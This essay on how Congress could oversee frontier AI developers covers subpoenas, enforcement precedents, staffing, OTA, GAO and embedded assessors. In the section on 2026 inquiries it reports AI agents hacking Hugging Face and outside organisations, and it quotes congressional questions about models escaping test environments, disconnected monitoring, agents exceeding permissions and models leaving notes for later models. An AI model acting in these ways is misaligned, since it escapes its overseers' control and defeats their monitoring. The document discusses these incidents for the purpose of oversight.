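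A congressional committee could examine the redacted material if the law entitled its members and expert staff to the unredacted reports. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it received a version with five passages that the public did not see. The company already prepares fuller texts for outsiders it trusts. Anthropic chooses those outsiders and decides how much of the evidence they may publish, so Congress can see the fuller texts only if the company invites it to.

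## Subpoenas and investigations

When an agency or company does not offer its records, a committee can issue a subpoena. Committees usually send a letter first, which has no legal force, and then negotiate. Most recipients reach an agreement before a court is involved, because a lawsuit could outlast the inquiry.

### Who may sign, and for what purpose

Both chambers give their committees subpoena power, and each committee's rules determine who can use it. In the House, most chairmen can sign a subpoena without a vote or the other party's consent. Most Senate committees require either the consent of the senior minority member or a majority vote. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee dropped that requirement for the 2025–26 Congress, according to *Congress' Subpoena and Oversight Changes Merit Businesses' Review*, by the lawyers Loeb, Ungar and Brady. A March 2025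 guide by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, noted that Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, also wanted the power to issue subpoenas alone.

House subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so a recipient who delays long enough may never have to comply unless the next chairman issues a new one. The Senate, however, regards itself as a continuing body because only a third of its members face election at a time.

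Courts will enforce a subpoena if the chamber has authorised the committee to study the subject, the inquiry serves a valid legislative purpose and the questions are relevant to the inquiry. The Supreme Court set out the purpose test in 1927, in a case about Mally Daugherty, a banker who had ignored a Senate subpoena during an inquiry into the Justice Department under his brother, a former attorney general. The Court held that the Senate could compel him to testify, even if the committee had no bill ready, because Congress cannot legislate well without information.

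The Court limited Congress's power to investigate in 1957. John Watkins, a labour organiser, had refused to tell a House committee about people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The justices threw out his contempt conviction because the committee had not explained how its questions were relevant, and said that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". An AI committee asking for records of safety incidents should easily satisfy both rulings, since members have already introduced bills on testing AI models.

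A recipient generally cannot sue to block a subpoena, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects the committee from such suits. The recipient has to comply, negotiate, or refuse and risk a charge of contempt of Congress.

### Enforcement

If a witness refuses to comply, the committee rules on the objections and can then vote to recommend that the whole chamber hold the witness in contempt. The chamber has three ways to act.

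| Route | Who acts after the chamber votes | What the witness risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal referral | The US attorney in Washington, a Justice Department official | Up to a year in jail and a fine | The department can decline to prosecute |
| Civil suit | The chamber's lawyers and a federal judge | A court order, then fines or jail for disobeying it | Appeals take months or years |
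| Detention by the chamber | The sergeant-at-arms, the chamber's chief security officer | Custody until the witness complies or the session ends | Neither chamber has detained a witness since the 1930s |

Criminal contempt punishes a witness for defying a subpoena but does not obtain the documents or testimony. The House voted in October 2021 to hold Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, in contempt for refusing to cooperate with its inquiry into the attack on the Capitol. He served four months in prison in 2024, more than a year after the inquiry had closed without his testimony.

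A civil suit is a better way to get information, and the Senate has an advantage in bringing one. A 1978 law lets the Senate's lawyers ask a federal court in Washington to enforce a subpoena. The House has no such law, so it authorises suits one by one and argues each time that the court can hear them. In 2020 an appeals court panel ruled that the House had no right to sue. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the parties settled in 2021 before it ruled.

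Either chamber can detain someone without going through a court or prosecutor. The Senate did this in the 1930s to William MacCracken, a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers on airmail contracts, and the Supreme Court upheld its power. Modern members have been reluctant to detain people. In July 2024 the House voted 210 to 204 against using this inherent power to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day.

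Executive officials can usually outlast a committee that subpoenas them. The 1978 law that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas excludes officials who withhold information on the government's behalf. The Justice Department, citing a 1984 opinion by its own lawyers, does not prosecute officials who refuse to comply on the president's instructions. That leaves civil suits by the House, which are uncertain and slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A House lawsuit over Justice Department records from a failed operation against gun smuggling lasted from 2012 to 2019.

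The House Oversight Committee's inquiry into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein has followed the same pattern. The Latin Times reported that Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Justice Department had been "unresponsive" to a subpoena from the previous summer. Yet Bill and Hillary Clinton, who no longer held office, agreed to testify once the committee prepared contempt proceedings against them. In April 2026 Pam Bondi did not appear for her deposition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats plan to hold Bondi and others who skip Epstein depositions* (2026). The reason given was that she could no longer testify as attorney general because Trump had dismissed her.

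### The atomic energy clause

Section 15(d) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) or a subcommittee "to require, by subpena or otherwise, the attendance of such witnesses" and the production of papers. It applied the criminal contempt law to anyone who refused. This statutory subpoena power was unusual at the time, since the House did not give all its standing committees this power until the mid-1970s.

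The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) seldom needed its subpoena power, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) already had a duty to volunteer information and needed the committee's goodwill, and both bodies wanted nuclear power to expand. A subpoena would have been of little use in the committee's quarrel with AEC chairman Lewis Strauss, because President Eisenhower's Justice Department would have had to prosecute him for defying it.

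A frontier AI developer has no such duty to Congress and needs its goodwill less, so an AI committee would have to rely on subpoenas much more than the JCAE did.

### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The Senate intelligence committee also had subpoena power when it began its largest investigation, but it relied on the CIA's cooperation. In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations in its secret prisons for terrorism suspects. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, offered the committee cables describing the sessions instead. Two staff members read them for about a year. They found that the interrogations were harsher than the CIA had told members, and on 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 to study the whole programme.

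Under an agreement with Leon Panetta, Hayden's successor, the CIA put its records on computers at a secure site in northern Virginia. Committee staff worked there on a drive that the agency was not supposed to access. CIA contractors read every document before passing it on, which slowed the work and contributed to costs that the agency put at more than $40 million. The staff eventually received more than six million pages.

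The committee could not interview the people involved. In August 2009 the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, and the CIA would not make its employees talk to the committee while they might face charges. Republican members withdrew from the study soon afterwards. The staff relied on transcripts of earlier interviews, many conducted by the CIA's inspector general. Republicans and former CIA directors later called the lack of new interviews a serious flaw. The White House also held back about 9,400 documents while it considered a claim of executive privilege that it never formally made.

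Because the CIA controlled the computers, it could also remove documents that staff had been able to read. In 2010 staff noticed that more than 900 documents or pages were missing, and the CIA apologised for removing them. The committee approved its report by 9 to 6 in December 2012, and the CIA sent a rebuttal the next June. By then, staff had found an internal CIA review on their computers that supported some of the findings the agency was disputing.

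In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to learn how staff had obtained that review. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairman, denounced the search on the Senate floor in March, and John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked Senate computers. In July the inspector general found that five employees had improperly entered the committee's drive and that some had read staff emails. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department charged nobody, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment.

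The committee voted 11–3 in April 2014 to publish its summary and findings, then spent eight months negotiating deletions. The roughly 500-page summary appeared on 9 December. It concluded that the CIA had held at least 119 people, 26 of whom did not meet its own standard for detention, and had repeatedly misinformed the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. It also found that harsh interrogation had not been an effective way to get intelligence, a finding the CIA disputed. The full report of more than 6,700 pages remains classified.

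The bulk records let staff compare what officials had told Congress with what their colleagues had written at the time, which no hearing could have done. But the study took nearly six years, and President Obama had ended the programme before the study began. The arrangement in Virginia is also a warning for AI, because a committee that read a developer's records on the developer's own system would let the company see which files interested staff and remove some of them. The committee could instead use a subpoena to demand copies.

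### Compelling a private company: Backpage

Backpage.com was a classified-advertising website and the leading American marketplace for sex adverts. In 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Claire McCaskill, began examining how the site screened out adverts for trafficked children. After Backpage resisted a broad subpoena, the subcommittee withdrew it and on 1 October sent the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, a narrower one with eight requests for documents.

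Ferrer objected that the First Amendment protected Backpage's decisions as a publisher. The subcommittee rejected his objections in November, but he produced few documents and did not attend a hearing. On 17 March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to take him to court, its first such vote in more than twenty years. Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered him on 5 August to comply with the three requests still in dispute. The appeals court refused to delay her order, and the Supreme Court did the same on 13 September.

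The documents Backpage had resisted handing over showed that it had used software to delete words such as "teenage" and "rape" from adverts before publishing them. The subcommittee reported this in January 2017, and Backpage closed its adult section as the report came out. Ferrer and his colleagues refused to answer questions at the hearing, citing their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. Federal agents shut the site in April 2018, and Ferrer pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering.

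In May 2017 the appeals court set aside Collyer's orders because the subcommittee had finished its work and the dispute was moot. It also held that courts could not make the Senate give the documents back. The case is therefore a weak legal precedent, but it shows that the procedure can work when both political parties support it. The Senate did not need a prosecutor, and Ferrer could not claim executive privilege.

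Enforcement still came almost a year after the narrower subpoena. AI companies release new models much faster than that. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and released a more powerful model on 3 September. A committee that had to go through litigation like the Backpage case would get records about models the company had already replaced, though the records could still show what its managers knew.

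### Trade secrets and privilege

A company cannot refuse a subpoena merely because the information is a trade secret or covered by a confidentiality agreement. It can ask for protection, such as closed-door testimony, redactions or letting staff read papers without keeping copies, but the committee decides whether to agree. Companies will bargain more readily with members they trust, so a record of keeping secrets is useful to a committee.

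Individuals can invoke the Fifth Amendment, but companies have no such right and must produce their records. Committees have long maintained that attorney–client privilege does not bind Congress because it comes from court-made law. The Supreme Court weakened that position in 2020, when it remarked in a case about Trump's financial records that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep the privilege, but the remark did not decide the point. A company must still claim the privilege properly. Collyer ruled that Ferrer had forfeited it by failing to raise it with the subcommittee in time.

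AI developers routinely involve lawyers in investigating incidents, and a broad claim of privilege could cover the most candid account of what went wrong. Privilege would protect legal advice and communications made to obtain it, but not the underlying facts or automatically generated system logs.

The executive branch can also try to stop a company from complying with a subpoena. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked it to tap phones for national security reasons. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court twice declined to choose between the two branches and pressed them to negotiate, and they eventually compromised. An AI developer that has classified contracts or shares unreleased models with federal testers could be caught in a similar dispute between Congress and the executive.

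Some companies may welcome a subpoena because it gives them a legal reason to disclose. The House Judiciary Committee said in *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) that its subpoenas let companies share documents without interference by foreign governments. Its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, had sent them to ten technology companies, including OpenAI and xAI. The companies had already produced thousands of internal documents about their dealings with European regulators, a subject the majority chose.

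### Questions to AI companies in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, members of both parties wrote to OpenAI. On 3 August Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked for a briefing. A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 28 colleagues sent a longer letter asking OpenAI to release the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

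Many of the questions concerned matters that only OpenAI could know:

- how often its models had reached the internet from a test environment without authorisation
- whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests
- what risk level the company had assigned to the models, who decided it, and whether the required safeguards were in place
- how often, in the past year, an agent used inside the company had exceeded its permissions
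- whether any model had left notes or code for later models to find

Casar also wrote to Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside organisations in separate incidents, and to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker. According to MeriTalk, 19 members signed the letter to Johnson, which requested hearings with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that members of the minority party cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Those decisions belonged to Johnson and the Republican chairmen.

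Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late. Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its response was "insufficient". The company had not released the logs and had largely referred him to published material, including its own reports and an outside review by METR and Redwood Research. A footnote mentioned earlier activity in May and June but did not describe it or give the number of incidents. Casar listed nine unanswered matters, including the disconnected monitoring and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the break-in. He also told Anthropic that most of his questions still lacked full answers. He gave both companies until 15 September but could not threaten them with a penalty.

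Members could not establish what the outside reviewers had seen. Casar wrote that the reviewers had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. In a letter of 9 September containing seven questions, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had given the reviewers data from a single week, and asked the company whether it had refused them anything. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that pursued Backpage, but he could not use its subpoena power alone while Republicans held the majority.

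A false statement to Congress is a crime even when the speaker is not under oath, but in investigations the law applies only to inquiries that a committee or another congressional body has authorised. It probably does not cover a company's misleading reply to a letter that members send on their own.

*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) describes other options open to a minority, including using rights in the chambers' rules, gathering information from other sources and publishing minority reports. Most were designed for overseeing the executive branch. For example, a 1928 law lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from a federal agency, but not from a company.

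Minority members can also obtain a subpoena if a few members of the majority join them. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, moved in an Oversight subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's Epstein files. Three Republicans voted with the Democrats, and the motion passed 8–2. Lee later signed Casar's letter to OpenAI, but no committee voted on a subpoena for the logs he wanted.

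A Republican chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, opened his own inquiry in September. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he sent Altman 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported that he also wanted detailed internal communications. OpenAI responded publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley's letter was no more binding than Casar's, but OpenAI had more reason to take his deadline seriously because he led a subcommittee of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, whose chairman could issue a subpoena without Democratic consent.

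### What testimony can add

Even with the majority's backing, interviewing an executive in person can leave basic questions unanswered. On 1 December 2026, House committees interviewed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, behind closed doors for 12 hours. They were investigating whether Nvidia's AI chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why the sales had stopped. He repeatedly referred members to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whom they were due to interview the next day.

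The oath did make some difference. In 2025 Huang had said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) followed three days later, so anyone can check the committees' summary against his words. But company records can supply sales figures that an executive cannot remember. Committees therefore often demand documents before they question the person in charge, as the Backpage inquiry tried to do.

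Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas in both chambers after the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists Democratic leaders' promises to investigate Nvidia and its dealings with the Commerce Department. Semafor reported in June that Democrats planned to examine Trump's administration through the companies that had courted it. They have a practical reason to do so, because a company cannot claim executive privilege for its own business records.

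A new House chairman could turn Casar's 23 questions into a subpoena with one signature. If OpenAI refused to comply, a criminal referral would go to Trump's Justice Department, which could decline to prosecute. A Senate committee would have a better route, because the Senate could vote to have its own lawyers enforce the subpoena in court, as it did with Ferrer.

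## Staff and technical expertise

A committee needs people to read the records it obtains and judge what they mean. Members rarely have time, and in the Senate's study of CIA detention their staff read the records. Interpreting an AI developer's test results would also require people who know how engineers train and test models.

### The atomic committee's experts

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) unusual freedom to hire. The Legislative Reorganization Act, passed that summer, generally limited standing committees to four professional and six clerical staff, but the JCAE could appoint whatever experts, consultants and technicians it thought necessary and set their pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's staff averaged about 20 over thirty years, not counting people on loan from federal agencies.

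All staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worked for the full committee, which lent them to its subcommittees for particular projects. In 1976 the committee said its staff were loosely organised into three groups, for military, civil and legal matters, because the subject was too varied and technical for stricter divisions. The senior members of both parties from each chamber had to confirm professional appointments, so neither party could fill the office with its own people. A pamphlet the committee printed in 1973 or 1974 lists 11 staff, including a retired Air Force colonel and a consultant from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

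The Act also let the committee use the personnel of the agencies it oversaw. Because of secrecy, few people outside the programme could have explained a weapon or reactor design to members. But the borrowed experts had learned the subject from the officials the committee was supposed to check, and most could expect to go back to work for them. Green and Rosenthal called the result a "legislative-administrative hybrid". Permanent staff could be just as close to the agencies, and some took jobs at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to Power Magazine. When Stuart Symington joined the committee in 1971, he was shocked by its relations with the AEC and the Pentagon. The committee's staff seemed allied with the Navy officers promoting nuclear submarines.

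Members could test some of this advice against their own experience. Turnover on the JCAE was low in both chambers, and senators could join without using up one of their limited committee assignments. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, sat on the committee from its first year until he left the House in 1974. By then he had heard nearly three decades of testimony, more than most of the officials who appeared before him.

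### Staff and budgets of the intelligence committees

The two intelligence committees have fewer than 80 staff between them to oversee eighteen agencies. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) and *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) count committee staff from the chambers' telephone directories, which may leave some people out. The budgets below come from the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Funding* (2025) and its matching figures for the Senate. The other four committees already handle parts of AI policy.

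| Committee | Staff | Authorised budget, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence | 42 (2022) | $18.0 million |
| House Intelligence | 35 (2023) | $18.6 million |
| Senate Commerce | 71 (2022) | $21.5 million |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | 105 (2022) | $28.7 million |
| House Energy and Commerce | 88 (2023) | $28.8 million |
| House Science | 44 (2023) | $15.2 million |

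Secrecy requirements take up part of the House intelligence committee's budget. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the committee, requested $19.2 million at a February 2025 hearing, published as the Committee on House Administration's *Committee Funding for the 119th Congress* (2025). His is the only House committee that works entirely inside a sealed facility for classified material. Its equipment cannot have wireless functions, so technicians have to physically modify much of it. The committee also runs its own classified computer network, which needed $431,000 of major work.

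Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, told the same hearing that many House committees had larger staffs for smaller and far less secretive agencies.

Members of Congress see classified material by virtue of their office, without a background check, but their staff need a security clearance. Senate Resolution 400 and the House rules require employees of the intelligence committees to swear in writing to keep their committee's secrets, even after they leave. Each committee decides on clearances in consultation with the director of national intelligence. Everyone on the House committee's staff must hold a top-secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence.

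Crawford said a clearance was not enough, because a newcomer might need several years to become expert in the programmes. He therefore looks for people who have already worked on them, and there are few. Such staff know where to look, but they bring the habits and friendships of the agencies they oversee. The Senate committee can also borrow agency employees, but only with the agency's prior consent (Congressional Record, 2025), whereas the JCAE had a statutory right to use them.

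Clearances would be less of a problem for an AI committee because companies' trade secrets are not classified. Companies would worry more about staff leaving to work for a competitor. A written oath like the intelligence committees' would partly address that concern because it continues to bind people after they leave.

### One staff or two

The 9/11 Commission wanted the intelligence committees to have a single nonpartisan staff, as the JCAE had. In October 2004 the Senate instead gave its committee's vice chairman, who comes from the minority party, control of at least 45 per cent of the money for personnel, and let each member choose one employee as a personal representative. In the House, the majority usually takes two-thirds of a committee's money and the minority one-third. Crawford promised at the 2025 hearing that Democrats could hire whom they liked with their share.

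Separate staffs for each party protect the minority, which still has people to read the files and prepare questions when the chairman has no interest in a subject. But two staffs may produce rival accounts of secret evidence, and the public has no way to choose between them. After Republicans withdrew from the Senate's study of CIA detention, Democratic staff wrote the report and the Republicans published a long rebuttal.

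The same committee avoided that split when it investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. Staff from both parties worked on the inquiry together, and members approved the fifth and final volume of the report by 14 votes to 1 in 2020. The inquiry also needed technical skills that the staff lacked. Facebook, Twitter and Google had given the committee data on accounts that a Russian company ran under fake American identities. The committee passed the data to two groups of outside researchers and published their analyses in December 2018. An AI committee could also use outside researchers, although developers would probably resist sharing unpublished safety tests more than the social media companies resisted sharing data on fake accounts.

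Congress already has a shared staff that handles companies' secrets. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which dates from 1926, employs economists, lawyers and accountants who serve both parties in both chambers. Tax law gives them access to confidential tax returns, and they review refunds of more than $5 million to large companies. They keep their jobs when control of a chamber changes. A similar staff would be useful for AI, where few experts are willing to work for Congress and each party now has to find its own.

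### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own office of technology experts. In the 1960s, presidents were asking members to approve fast-growing budgets for weapons and space. NASA's budget, for example, rose from $500 million to $1.9 billion in two years, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, published by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded. Members wanted advice that did not come from the agencies requesting the money, so in 1972 they passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to help Congress foresee the effects of new technologies.

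Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. Committee chairmen requested most of its studies. The staff assembled a panel of scientists, business people and campaigners for each study, and the finished report usually set out several policies without recommending one. OTA had about 200 staff and cost roughly $20 million a year towards the end. *What Would OTA Be Doing Right Now?*, from OTA Blueprint, an anonymous website that argues for such an office, puts OTA's output at 750 reports.

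Some of this work relied on secret information. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote an OTA paper, with access to classified material, on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. It concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon office running the programme asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and kept it in print. In 1988 a second study warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war. After a long dispute over classification, OTA left several chapters out of the public version.

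Experts on loan to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would have found it hard to write a paper like Carter's. He worked under contract to Congress, so the Pentagon could complain to the Office of Technology Assessment but could not reassign him.

Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own budget, won both chambers in 1994. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed in September 1995. Critics said it was slow, duplicated the work of other congressional offices and leaned towards the Democrats. Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2025) that OTA "got into trouble in part" because of its prominent work on subjects such as Star Wars. That work may have lost it support, but the new majority was also making cuts across Congress. According to Petersen's figures, House committee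 staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, and numbered 1,170 in 2023.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for it in 2019, but the final law left the money out. In a letter released in November 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is running to become majority leader, proposed re-establishing OTA. He wants the office to be independent of the executive branch, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

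A revived OTA could teach members how AI systems work and what regulating them would involve, but it would be less useful for overseeing a particular company. The original office's studies often took more than a year, longer than a leading model now stays current, and it relied on cooperation because it could not compel a company to share anything. A committee with subpoena power could get a company's documents and ask OTA's staff to interpret them, if the law allowed the two bodies to share confidential material.

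### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of OTA's job. It piloted a technology assessment in 2002 at Congress's request, and in January 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years. The team writes long assessments and two-page briefings on new technologies and advises committees informally. In 2021 GAO published a framework for checking how federal agencies use AI, with questions about their data, the performance of their systems and the people responsible for them.

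GAO has a legal right to most federal agencies' records and can sue for them, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. Its access to private companies' records is generally limited to those connected with federal contracts and grants. It could therefore examine how the Defense Department tested a model before buying it, but it could not demand the results of tests the developer ran for its own purposes. Congress would have to extend GAO's access to such records by statute.

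The technology team's position is also insecure, because the head of GAO created it and a successor could close it. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but the final law kept it level. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created, released a draft bill in July 2026 that would write the team into law. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes the team as an unbiased source of analysis for all committees and offices. A companion draft, NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would add a congressional science and technology adviser with a separate office.

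### Hiring people who understand AI

Congress cannot match what AI companies pay. In 2025 the House capped staff salaries at $225,700 a year, and most committee staff earned much less. That year Anthropic advertised for researchers to study the inner workings of its models at $315,000 to $560,000, plus equity. The House Science Committee's entire budget, about $7.6 million a year, would cover only 13 salaries at the top of that range.

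Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, told the 2025 budget hearing that the committee also loses staff to federal agencies, which can offer scientists and engineers special pay. The committee's budget was cut by more than 26 per cent between 2010 and 2013. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said the budget did not return to its 2010 level until 2024, a comparison that does not adjust for the rise in prices of more than 40 per cent over that period.

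Congress does not publish figures on its staff's technical training. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide who founded the TechCongress fellowship programme, found only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff in the mid-2010s. The situation has improved since. Lofgren said most of her staff had advanced degrees or backgrounds in the fields they oversaw, and some had advanced degrees in AI. She did not say how many, and her staff also had to cover subjects such as space and fusion energy. Few members of Congress can check their staff's advice. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in AI, but Babin told the hearing that he was no expert.

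Much of the recent expertise has come from fellowships, in which an outside organisation pays a specialist to work in a congressional office, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. TechCongress began placing engineers and computer scientists in 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service later placed fellows who specialise in AI and biosecurity. The programmes cost the host offices almost nothing, and some fellows stay on as permanent staff.

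The funding has drawn criticism. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported six AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to research on AI risk, had paid for Horizon's fellows. The programmes replied that funders did not direct the fellows' work. Funders can still affect which specialists apply and which subjects they know best without contacting any fellows.

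Length of service matters more when staff handle secret material. A fellow who needs a clearance could spend much of the year waiting for it, and one who reads a developer's unpublished tests might be looking for a job at a rival company a few months later. Fellows are better suited to drafting bills and preparing hearings. A committee that handled company secrets would need permanent employees bound by a lasting oath of secrecy, and it would probably need the JCAE's power to set pay to recruit them. It would also need conflict-of-interest rules for former AI company employees, many of whom own shares in the firms they would examine.

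Committees could fill some of the gaps by borrowing staff. The Commerce Department employs people who test frontier models, and GAO has its own technologists. The Commerce testers would depend less on the AI companies than the JCAE's borrowed engineers depended on the AEC, because the government pays the testers' salaries. But they would be a poor choice for judging whether their own department had tested a model properly.

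### Embedded assessors

Some of the outsiders who know most about unreleased models are now embedded assessors, evaluators who work inside AI companies with staff-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
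| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see | What falls within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's additional assessors include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for studying what happens inside models.

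Six people who can question a developer's engineers and compare its public statements with its internal records could probably learn more about it than any congressional committee's present staff. A committee would see only the documents it knew to ask for.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for the Federal Reserve or another regulator. Banks must admit them by law and cannot choose them, limit their questions or edit their findings. Embedded assessors work under an agreement that the company can decline to renew. Redactions can also remove the most important evidence, as they did in METR's October review of Anthropic's automated research.

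The assessors also have no duty to inform Congress. A committee could subpoena their notes or call them to testify, but after it had done so once or twice, companies would probably begin to restrict what assessors saw. A law entitling the committee to every assessor's unredacted report would be less damaging, because companies would know the terms in advance and could not avoid them by ending an agreement with one organisation.

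Congress could also change who decides which assessors are qualified. Under *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from Rep. Obernolte's office released in June, licensed outside bodies would audit developers' compliance and assess whether their plans for managing catastrophic risk were adequate. Auditors would have a reason to be strict if they could lose their licences for careless work, but they would also have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them, as public companies do with accountants.

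A committee would still need a few technical staff of its own to make use of the assessors' reports. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and a reader without a technical background might take this as approval of the company's safeguards. Someone who saw that METR's judgment rested mainly on the models' limits would know to ask for the deleted passages on monitoring and to ask again when the next model came out.

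## Jurisdiction, legislation and control of money

Technical staff can warn a committee that an agency or company is taking a dangerous risk. To act on the warning, the committee needs jurisdiction, meaning the right to handle bills and conduct oversight on a subject, and some power over the organisation's money or leaders. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) had a great deal of power over the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The intelligence committees have less power over the agencies because they share jurisdiction with older committees. No committee has much power over a frontier AI developer.

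### One committee for two chambers

Section 15(b) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required both chambers to send the JCAE every bill that related primarily to the AEC or to "the development, use, or control of atomic energy". For most of the JCAE's existence, the only other committees with a say over atomic energy were the Appropriations committees. A member who disliked the JCAE's approach could not take a rival bill to a friendlier committee.

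The 18 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy voted as a single body, so ten votes carried a motion whichever chamber they came from. Nine representatives and one senator could outvote the other eight senators. A conference committee, which reconciles House and Senate versions of a bill, instead requires a majority of each chamber's negotiators to approve a proposal.

The Congressional Research Service describes how the committee usually handled a bill to authorise AEC programmes:

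1. The committee's leaders introduced the administration's proposal in both chambers at once.
2. After hearings, the committee wrote a new bill and sent it to each chamber with an identical report.
3. The second chamber to act normally passed the first chamber's version, or the two exchanged a few amendments.
4. If they still disagreed, each chamber chose its negotiators from its own members of the JCAE, so the committee negotiated with itself.

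Only four of the annual authorisation bills needed that last step, the latest for the 1963 fiscal year. An agency that dislikes a bill can normally hope for a better version from the other chamber, or for a deadlock that kills the bill. The AEC had no second committee to turn to, so it settled most differences with the JCAE before the bill reached the floor.

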